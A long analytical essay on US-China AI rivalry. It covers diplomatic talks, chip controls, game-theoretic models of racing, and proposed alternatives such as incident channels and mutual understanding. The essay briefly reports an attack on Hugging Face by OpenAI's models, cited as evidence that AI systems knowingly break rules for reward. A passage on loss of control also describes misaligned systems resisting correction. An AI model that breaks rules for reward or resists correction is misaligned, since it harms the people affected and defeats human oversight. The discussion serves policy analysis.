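# Alternatives to an AI Arms Race Between the United States and China

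## The AI race and the record of official talks

Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of the main fields of rivalry between the United States and China, whose companies build almost all of the most capable systems. American officials and executives often describe the rivalry as a race that one country will win and the other will lose. Scholars, former officials and some of the same executives have proposed other ways for the two governments to handle it. These range from modest steps to help each side learn more about the other's intentions to placing some advanced AI under shared institutions.

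An AI arms race, in the strict sense, is a contest in which each country speeds up AI development mainly because it fears the other will get ahead. People also speak more loosely of a race to sell chips, to use AI in factories and armies, or to be the first to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental work. Only the race to superintelligence has anything like a finish line, and nobody knows whether reaching it first would bring a lasting advantage. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

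(One trap for readers of recent news: in 2026 President Donald Trump began calling all AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. An American official who mentions SI may mean nothing grander than a chatbot.)

### Who speaks of a race

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study how trade with China affects national security, made the plainest official call to race in November 2024. In its annual report, the commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. The programme would aim to build artificial general intelligence, AI that equals or surpasses people across all kinds of mental work.

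Trump has described AI as a race throughout his second term. His administration titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes him as believing that beating China matters most. He therefore favors leaving developers alone. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), he went into his September summit with Chinese president Xi Jinping arguing for unfettered development to keep the American lead.

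Company leaders' positions are harder to classify. They usually argue that they cannot escape the race, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Yet on 23 September 2026 the heads of two leading American developers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, asked the UN Security Council for shared international rules. Altman added that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can slow down. Four months before this appeal, Anthropic had published a report on "global AI leadership" that stressed how much advanced chips matter to the American lead. People often quote this part of the company's position separately from its call for shared rules.

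Chinese officials seldom talk in public of winning an AI race with the United States. They usually speak of "AI for good", human control and every country's right to develop the technology, and they present American technology restrictions as the obstacle. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg described its pitch to the developing world as sharing AI so that a few American companies do not dominate it. This difference in language is poor evidence that China is making less effort than the United States. A 2017 State Council plan set the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and official speeches emphasise technological self-reliance.

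### Models, chips and adoption in late 2026

American companies have the strongest publicly available models. Chinese developers are some months behind, but they make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Capability rankings don't measure the reach that this openness gives Chinese models. Clément Delangue, head of the American company Hugging Face, told the Security Council about an attack on his firm by OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026. His staff first tried to defend themselves with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. By Roytburg's account, they then fought off the attack with an open model from China.

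The dispute over how much of China's progress is home-grown centres on distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The new model can gain much of the stronger one's skill at a fraction of the original cost. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but American companies object when a competitor does it to theirs without permission. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Anthropic's report of May 2026, as summarised by Fudan University in Shanghai, named three routes by which Chinese laboratories could narrow the gap to a few months: large-scale distillation, loopholes in US chip rules and access to computing power abroad.

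The effect of a pause by American AI companies depends on how much Chinese models advance by copying American ones. If they advance largely by copying, a pause would slow both countries, because each American advance also helps China progress. If Chinese laboratories could keep up the same pace alone, they would take the lead during an American pause. Public evidence does not settle the question, and companies on both sides have an interest in the answer.

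The American advantage is probably widest in compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. The US aims to preserve this advantage through export controls, which are government limits on selling or renting technology abroad. The Commerce Department introduced the first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly. Sellers need a licence to supply China with chips above a set performance level, chiefly those of the American company Nvidia. Separate rules restrict exports of the machines that Chinese factories would need to make comparable chips. Some members of Congress want to restrict these machines further. Fudan University noted that a House committee had advanced the MATCH Act, a bill meant to align allied countries' controls on such equipment with American ones.

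Trump has both loosened and tightened the chip rules. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but no longer the company's best, to approved Chinese customers. Deliveries to ten cleared Chinese buyers were still stalled when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*.

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict Chinese access to chips. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the new steps also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Restricting chip shipments to China does little to stop a Chinese company from using the same chips in a third country over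 the internet.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He also said that Chinese customers had ordered few of them while building up their own industry, which he judged to be "probably many years behind". Bessent was defending the policy, and low orders are weak evidence of how good Chinese chips are, because Chinese authorities have at times discouraged companies from buying American chips. A company may therefore not order a chip even if it badly needs it.

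Adoption, meaning how widely people and businesses use AI, is the hardest comparison to make because no agreed measure covers chatbot users, factories and ministries alike. Chinese policy puts great weight on it. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for uptake of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. These are goals, and meeting them would show little about how much useful work the systems do. The targets suggest that Chinese and American officials may have different contests in mind when they talk about leadership in AI.

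### Official contact, 2024 to 2026

The two governments have been talking about AI, on and off, since before Trump's return to office.

- 14 May 2024, Geneva: American and Chinese delegations held the first government talks devoted to AI. They issued no joint statement.
- 16 November 2024, Lima: President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
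- 14–15 May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi discussed AI at a two-day summit. According to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026), Trump said they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked which ones, he said "standard guardrails". They signed nothing on the subject.
- 20 September 2026, New York: Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, prepared for the next summit. They discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Four days later China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI.
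- 23–25 September 2026, Washington: during Xi's state visit the governments agreed to set up a regular AI Dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents.
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi met for the third time that year, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies.
- Mid-December 2026, Miami: the two are due to meet again at the G20 summit of large economies.

Officials of the previous US administration had already held talks on AI in Geneva, which the ministry ignored when it referred to a "first dialogue." The talks that began in September 2026 were a new series that grew out of economic diplomacy. Bessent and He are their countries' senior trade negotiators, which gives AI safety powerful sponsors but also means it is discussed alongside tariffs and chips. Roytburg listed looser chip controls among Xi's main requests in Washington, and negotiators may well try to trade concessions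 on AI safety for concessions on chips, or the reverse.

The Washington talks produced the firmest result so far, because each government put it in writing. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both texts, which use almost the same wording to set out a dialogue on risks and benefits, a further exchange in the autumn and a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, gave the same terms. The two texts differ slightly on timing, as the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text has "in November 2026". The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported, but the Chinese text calls the technology AI throughout.

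The two governments have agreed on a forum but are still far from agreeing on what to do in it. Berkowitz pointed out that neither side had explained what sort of incident would justify using the channel, or what each would tell the other. It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described a summit without major breakthroughs. The governments did also promise faster work on military crisis communications, and analysts saw value in working groups that might keep disputes from escalating. That assessment seems fair, since the two leaders could report only a conversation in May and had a standing forum by the end of September.

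### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The Shenzhen meeting is harder to assess, since the two governments described it differently and the American side gave more than one version.

Before the Washington summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. But Xi, standing next to him hours later, spoke of the responsibility to manage the technology and keep it under human control. The two leaders differed again in November, when Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for cooperation on safety.

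On the same day, however, Trump spoke of common ground. Reports that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" trace back to his remarks. According to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish item that relays Reuters, he told NBC News that he and Xi thought it positive to have guardrails, at least at a minimal level. Asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions. Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels* (2026), a Dutch agency story, attributes a similar statement to a Fox News interview. The headline of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents the remark as an agreement, although the article also reports that Trump admitted they had not discussed definitions and that he refused, that same day, to accept strong regulation of AI.

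No joint text setting out minimum guardrails had become public by early December. The phrase is best read as Trump's description of a shared attitude.

Bessent was more specific. On 20 November he said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which he called one of the trip's main achievements. In his view, competition between the two countries would not affect the pledge. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, mentions neither the military pledge nor the guardrails. It reports Xi saying that the two countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" against AI safety risks and ensure that AI stays under human control, but does not say that Trump agreed. The only joint decision it reports is to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship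 of strategic stability".

The accounts do not contradict each other, and governments often leave out of their summaries what the other side wants to publicize. However, the only source for the military pledge is one American official, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how it would work. The September documents are therefore a better guide to what both governments have accepted.

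### The alternatives, by how much they ask

Proposed alternatives to a race differ mainly in what each government would have to give up. They can be ranked roughly from least to most demanding.

- Knowledge. Officials, scholars and company staff find out what the other country is building and why. The two countries can also work on AI safety separately and exchange methods. Nobody has to slow down, but each side must reveal something and take the other's answers seriously.
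- Warning. Each government tells the other about dangerous AI incidents, which means admitting failures to a rival. The channel agreed in Washington belongs here.
- Self-limitation. Both sides hold back from something they could do, by declaration or by matched steps, without inspectors. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is the clearest existing case.
- Inspected limits. The governments restrict some kinds of AI development and accept checks on whether they comply. Those checks could expose chips, data centres and research that both countries guard closely.
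- Shared ownership. The two countries build, control or profit from some advanced AI together, so that neither can decide alone how to use it.

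## Whether racing is the rational choice

Each of these alternatives would require a government to give something up, and a government that believes it must win a race will be reluctant to do that. That reluctance is reasonable if racing serves the country's interests, so that assumption needs to be tested before the question of whether racing would be good for the world.

### The argument and its assumptions

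The most careful version of the case comes from two philosophers who reject it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count a country as racing when its AI policy aims above all at reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. Such a country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. The argument for doing so has four assumptions:

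- Someone can build AGI soon.
- A country that controls AGI while its rivals lack it gains a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough superiority to dominate the whole world.
- National security and prosperity depend on which country gets that advantage.
- A rival is already racing or is likely to start.

To act on the argument, a government must also believe that it can win and that winning would be safe.

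The belief that AGI is near has gained support since 2025. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that AI agents already do a crucial part of the engineering behind new AI systems.

The case for racing depends mostly on the claim that AI would give the winner decisive power. In September 2026 Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away from the United States on AI, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). That would be an odd thing to say about an ordinary commercial lead, since a country that falls behind in cars or aircraft can catch up later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the loser of an AI race could also catch up, unless the winner had the means to dominate it.

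### Whether a country can win

The argument for racing depends on the assumption that, beyond some level of AI capability, a country could dominate any less capable rival, even one only slightly behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it at least as plausible that domination requires a large gap. If so, the leader would have to pull far ahead and stay there long enough to turn better software into military power. They cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which gives little reason to expect this to happen quickly. Armies would still need factories to build large numbers of drones and other weapons.

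A trailing country can also do a lot to stop the gap from opening. It can distil the leader's models or steal them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three in 2025 on a five-level scale of AI security, where the top level means stopping attacks by the best-resourced states. If theft failed, a desperate rival might sabotage the leader's data centres or fire missiles at them.

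Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that leads in AI don't last even without such drastic measures. On a website where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, attributes the narrowing to falling costs, open publication and researchers who change jobs. The cost of running AI models fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, and training costs also fell steeply. A follower can therefore match the previous year's best models for a fraction of what the leader paid.

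Those scores are nearly two years old, and they probably made the two countries look closer than they were. When the best systems approach the top of a test, their scores bunch together even if one is clearly better at harder work. Estimates of the American lead in months are more informative. In September 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* put American laboratories six months to a year ahead. Chris McGuire, who wrote it, led US-China AI policy in Biden's National Security Council. The Chinese company Moonshot claims a smaller gap, saying that its Kimi K3 model, released in July, performs about as well as the best available American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. By either estimate, the American lead is far shorter than several years.

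A short lead might still be enough if AI starts to improve itself. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from a research firm, treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, as central to the debate over American technology controls. If AI doubled the pace of research in both countries, a rival six months behind would trail by twice as much capability as before. If the leader's research sped up first, the gap would be wider still. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant for the sake of argument that such explosive self-improvement is likely. They reply that people are more likely to lose control of AI the faster it advances, and that a country that has lost control of its AI would not dominate any other country.

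The United States could also lose the race. Rendall and colleagues list being overtaken as one of three dangers of racing, since at most one country can win and nothing guarantees that it would be the United States. Washington could provoke China into an all-out effort and so create the competitor it fears. The other two dangers they describe, war and loss of control over AI, would hurt the winner as well.

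### Whether winning would be safe

An AI race could lead to war in several ways. One is that faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis, so a government might hand nuclear decisions to machines. Rendall and colleagues note that the Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system for automating a launch, and suggest that a weaker state losing ground might be tempted to do something similar. The Biden-Xi statement of 2024 and the pledge on military AI that Bessent reported after Shenzhen both address this danger.

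Neither addresses uncertainty over who is stronger. Nobody can measure AI capability the way they can count missile silos by satellite, so each side might enter a crisis expecting to win. A state might also fear that its rival could use AI to find its submarines and mobile launchers, making a disarming first strike possible. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would prevent even a superintelligence from finding them, but a government that wrongly fears a first strike may still attack first.

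It is harder to say whether a country would go to war to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues give reasons for doubt: officials may dismiss the idea as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. Advocates of racing argue that the winner would gain decisive power, but the more convincing this argument is, the more reason the loser has to attack before that happens.

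Loss of control has no precedent in earlier arms races. Developers train AI systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, but they cannot tell which goals produced it, so a system that behaves well in training may behave differently elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. A far more capable system with the wrong goals could resist correction and do people great harm without being hostile to them.

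A race also leaves less time to solve this problem. If racing doubles the speed of development, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose, safety researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a more powerful one arrives. Advocates of speed reply that researchers need advanced models to study and could use them as assistants, so slower AI would mean slower safety research too. That is a fair point about technical work, but a worrying test result is of little use if competitive pressure keeps the developer from stopping, and faster AI development does not speed up legislatures or treaty negotiations.

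Even perfectly obedient AI would still pose some dangers. A small group could use it to seize power, or people could gradually hand over so many decisions to it that they no longer governed themselves.

### The security dilemma and two games

A government might accept all this and still race because it expects its rival to. American restraint would then leave most of the danger in place and let China win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it knew for certain that its rival would race no matter what. They argue that no country is in that position, because each country's choice affects the other's.

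The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of this trap in 1978, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe, leaving both worse off even if neither wants war. Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Frontier AI fits the second condition, since the same model can find software flaws to repair or to exploit. Whether AI makes attack easier overall is still in dispute.

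Jervis used two games to show why some rivals cooperate and others don't. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the stag hunt, which comes from a story by Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Each hunter will stay unless they doubt that the others will.

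A simple example shows how AI could fit either game. Mutual restraint is worth 6 to each country. If one country races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets 2, unless a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. If the probability of catastrophe in this case is r, the expected payoffs are 10(1 − r) and 2(1 − r). If both race, the probability of catastrophe is q and each country's expected payoff is 5(1 − q).

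| What the countries do | A's payoff when r = 0.1 and q = 0.1 | A's payoff when r = 0.5 and q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| A races alone | 9 | 5 |
| B races alone | 1.8 | 1 |
| Both race | 4.5 | 2 |

When both risks are 10 per cent, racing is a country's best choice whatever its rival does. Racing gives it a payoff of 9 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 4.5 instead of 1.8 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 4.5 each, although each would get 6 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone would not solve it, because a country that knew its rival would hold back would still race. The payoffs would have to change, for example through a penalty for racing.

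At the higher risks the game is a stag hunt, in which each country does best to match the other. If the rival holds back, a country gets 6 from holding back and 5 from racing, but if the rival races, it gets 1 from holding back and 2 from racing. The game becomes a stag hunt above r = 0.4, where the payoff from racing while the rival holds back, 10(1 − r), falls below the 6 from holding back too.

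In the second game, with these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Restraint requires less trust when the shared danger is greater. If r rises to 0.6 and q to 0.7, a chance of about one in four that the rival will hold back is enough.

Each government chooses according to its own beliefs about the danger, and those beliefs may differ. Suppose Washington puts both risks at 10 per cent while Beijing believes the higher figures. Washington will race whatever Beijing does. If Beijing realises this, its best reply is to race too, so one optimistic government is enough to start a race that the other does not want. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind. In this example, a country would race at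 any risk below 40 per cent, even if its rival held back.

If safety research cut r from 0.5 to 0.3, a race would be less deadly, but racing alone would be worth 7 and would tempt both countries again.

The model uses invented numbers and treats the countries as equals, though one is ahead. Each country chooses once between all-out racing and complete restraint, whereas real governments can speed up by degrees and react to each other. The model omits companies and third countries, and it assumes that mutual restraint carries no risk. Its results depend heavily on scoring catastrophe at 0, only slightly worse than the 2 a country gets when its rival wins. If catastrophe scored −50, the game would become a stag hunt at a risk of about 7 per cent. The model also ignores cheating and the time available to respond to it, both of which the model of a pause agreement, under verified limits, includes.

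Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use different numbers and get a less clear-cut result. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and racing alone to 3 because they doubt it would bring decisive power. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs racing is still never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races. Their case therefore also depends on a country being able to influence whether its rival races, which the United States cannot do if China is already committed to racing.

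### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues do not think China is obviously racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on the politics of AI, who attributes the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence almost entirely to "US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain if Washington believes the story.

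Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, reads Chinese policy similarly. Xi has told his country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, but Werbach thinks AGI matters less to leading Chinese developers, who see AI as a means to other ends. In his view, Beijing, like the Biden administration, treats AI as a race that a country can lead, while the Trump administration treats it as one that a country can win.

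Chinese developers' openness also suggests that their government does not see its best models as the key to world domination. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 within weeks of releasing it, which a government with that view would be unlikely to allow. However, publishing weights also helps a company that is behind attract users, and the practice might end if Chinese models took the lead.

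There is also evidence on the other side. McGuire wrote in September 2026 that China still believes it can surpass the United States, and that both governments see leadership in AI as a matter of survival and reducing AI risks as secondary. His old job gave him a close view of Chinese policy, but also a stake in the American policy he led. Some Chinese executives talk about superintelligence. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, called it the ultimate goal in September 2025. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic complained about distillation again in July 2026. The distillation is good evidence of a wish to catch up, but weaker evidence of a plan to reach superintelligence first, because a developer that learns from the leader's models will find it hard to surpass them that way.

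The public record is consistent with China making a determined effort to catch up in AI and use it across its economy. It does not show that superintelligence is the government's overriding priority, though it cannot rule out a secret programme. The United States hasn't raced consistently either. Rendall and colleagues point to its decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, which a country determined to reach superintelligence first would probably not have made.

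China could still start racing because it believes that America is. In *Beyond the AI Race*, the Chinese scholar Xiao suggests that talk of a race could cause this by rewarding speed and leading officials to interpret even precautions as hostile moves. In a stag hunt, such talk can do damage because it makes each side think the other is less likely to hold back.

### The case for keeping a lead

A country can seek a lead without racing in the full sense. It could, for example, slow its rival with export controls while keeping strict safety rules at home. Many objections to racing apply less strongly to this policy.

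Bessent set out the administration's position in remarks for the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences as they compete for supremacy and cooperate on shared risks. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

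In June, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to the headline of Seth (2026), *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. A month earlier, he had called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and said the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails, according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If he is right, the American lead makes cooperation possible. China did agree in September to regular talks, but perhaps because AI's dangers threaten it too. The talks would not remove the temptation to race unless they also addressed the speed of development.

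McGuire bases his argument on the history of arms control. He believes the two countries will eventually need an agreement on dangerous AI but that one is "exceedingly unlikely" now. Rivals have limited their strategic weapons, he argues, either when they were already at parity or when one had concluded that it could not win. His main example of the latter is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, because Mikhail Gorbachev had decided that his country could no longer afford the competition. China has drawn no such conclusion about AI. McGuire therefore wants Washington to convince Beijing that China will never catch up, so that Beijing prefers an early deal. In December, after senators had questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips reaching China, he returned to the importance of the lead in *After Jensen Huang’s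 Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

Most of the treaties McGuire lists were reached at parity, which suggests another route. He passes over it because he wants to preserve the American lead. His preferred route has a serious drawback, because a nuclear power that expects to lose for good may see war as its last chance. China may also refuse to give in. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept an agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. Like McGuire, he favours pressure, but he would use the threat of throttling to obtain a mutual deal.

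Another argument for a lead is that it gives developers time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it by using the time to make its systems safe. A developer a year ahead could stop for six months to do this and still finish first. This is probably the best reason for a safety-minded person to want an American lead, because a developer with a rival right behind it could not stop that long without being overtaken.

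Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States could win the race and then use its lead to make AI safe. It would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, then persuade or force China to accept its safety rules. It would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. An American monopoly on superintelligence could even help a dictator take power in the United States.

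Abiri argues that a country that gives up safety rules to get ahead accepts "permanent risks for temporary benefits" if rivals acquire the same dangerous capabilities a few months later. He is arguing against deregulation, so his objection applies less to a plan that keeps the rules and relies on chip controls. But the size of the lead limits that plan too. McGuire estimates that the United States could pause AI development for at most six months to a year before China caught up, and for less time if Chinese developers had already copied its latest models. If American systems were still unsafe by then, the United States would have to resume development anyway, let China pull ahead, or ask China to stop too.

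## Mutual understanding: knowing what the other side intends

Mutual understanding means each side has accurate beliefs about the other's aims, vocabulary, institutions and fears. It demands less than any other alternative to a race, because neither government has to slow down. Before the United States could ask China to stop, it would need to know what China is trying to do, and China would need to know why the United States was asking.

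Understanding differs from trust, which is the expectation that the other side will behave well. An American official who knew exactly what Chinese leaders wanted from AI might trust them less as a result. Understanding also does not require agreement. The dispute over chip controls continues even though Washington knows that Beijing wants them loosened and Beijing knows why Washington resists.

Accurate beliefs matter even between hostile states, because a mistaken belief can start a race that neither wants. Suppose that, in the stag hunt with the higher risks, both governments are willing to hold back, but each thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that the other will. That chance is too low to make restraint worthwhile, so both race and each gets a payoff of 2 instead of 6.

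A government that thinks its rival is reckless has a further reason to hurry, since it would rather its own developers, whom it considers more careful, reached dangerous capabilities first. If each government believes this about the other, both will speed up, and each will confirm the other's belief that it is reckless.

Mutual understanding can slow a race driven by fear, but not one driven by ambition. In a prisoner's dilemma, learning the rival's intentions doesn't change either side's best choice.

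### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (freedom from accidents) and security (protection from enemies). In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, translated in the English version as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers on the need for safeguards.

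Alex Colville urged caution in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). He pointed to standards that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025 with input from ten of the same companies. The standards require developers to guard against 31 risks and test their models on at least 2,000 questions. The first risks listed are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. One set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

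Colville's evidence shows that Chinese rules put political control first. It doesn't show that Chinese developers are indifferent to accidents, since some of the 31 risks also appear in international standards. Americans who translate *anquan* as "safety" may overestimate how much the two countries have in common, while those who equate it with censorship may overlook the worries the countries share.

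English names can cause similar trouble in Chinese. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 to signal a change of priorities. A Chinese translator would normally translate both "safety" and "security" as *anquan*, so a Chinese reader could miss the change.

### Two names for one dialogue

When reporters asked about the White House's use of "super intelligence" after the Washington summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The answer does not commit China to using the American term, and the spokesperson continued to use the term "AI".

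Because of this mismatch, a Chinese analyst who translates an American document literally could mistake a routine chatbot programme for part of a drive to build superintelligence in the researchers' sense. A message about an "SI incident" could also sound more alarming in Beijing than its sender intended.

The governments also differ on what the dialogue is for, and agreeing on its name would not resolve that. Xi wants international cooperation on AI governance, but Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

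### Hawkish and softened translations

Many American policymakers depend on a few specialists to tell them what Chinese leaders say. In October 2025, the research organisation RAND complained that some of these specialists choose needlessly aggressive translations. *‘Hawkish’ interpretations rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation*, published in Pearls and Irritations, describes one of RAND's examples, *xianshouqi*, a board-game term that literally means "first hand". Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, translated it as "offensive moves" and cited it as evidence of a more assertive Chinese strategy. RAND preferred "taking the initiative".

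RAND's milder translation is probably closer to the original, but Doshi could still be right about the strategy, because a country can take the initiative for aggressive purposes.

Governments sometimes create the confusion themselves. In a January 2025 call with Secretary of State Marco Rubio, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, used a proverb that can mean "you had better know what you are doing". China softened it to "I hope you will act accordingly" in its English statement, and Rubio later denied that Wang had warned him. A better translator could have told Rubio about the discrepancy, but China may have wanted its audiences at home and abroad to hear different messages.

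### Superintelligence or industry

The two countries also attach different weight to superintelligence. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, compares their approaches in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). He says the United States follows a "model-centric" path, concentrating money and chips on a few companies to reach artificial general intelligence. China, in his account, spreads computing power and AI across its economy and treats general intelligence as a capability to build up along the way. Lu says that Chinese strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept.

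In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators render this as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", which could mean little more than a versatile chatbot. An American reader's view of Chinese ambitions may therefore depend on the translation.

Chinese company heads have also become more open about artificial general intelligence. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that the leaders of DeepSeek and Z.ai have both recently discussed it in public. Washington could wrongly take such remarks, or a national network of data centres meant mainly for industry, as evidence of a government plan to reach superintelligence first. Beijing could make the same mistake about American executives, whose ambitions sometimes differ from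 their government's.

### What the two publics think

Surveys can correct some guesses about what people in each country fear, but they reveal little about what either government intends. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) provide the best direct comparison, a December 2025 survey of seven countries that included 2,036 people in China and 2,012 in the United States. Respondents in both countries strongly agreed that AI requires regulation.

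Participants then chose between pairs of hypothetical policies that differed in whether they favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Americans clearly preferred safety to innovation. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). People in the other five countries preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans showed no clear preference. Neither government therefore faces much public demand for a treaty.

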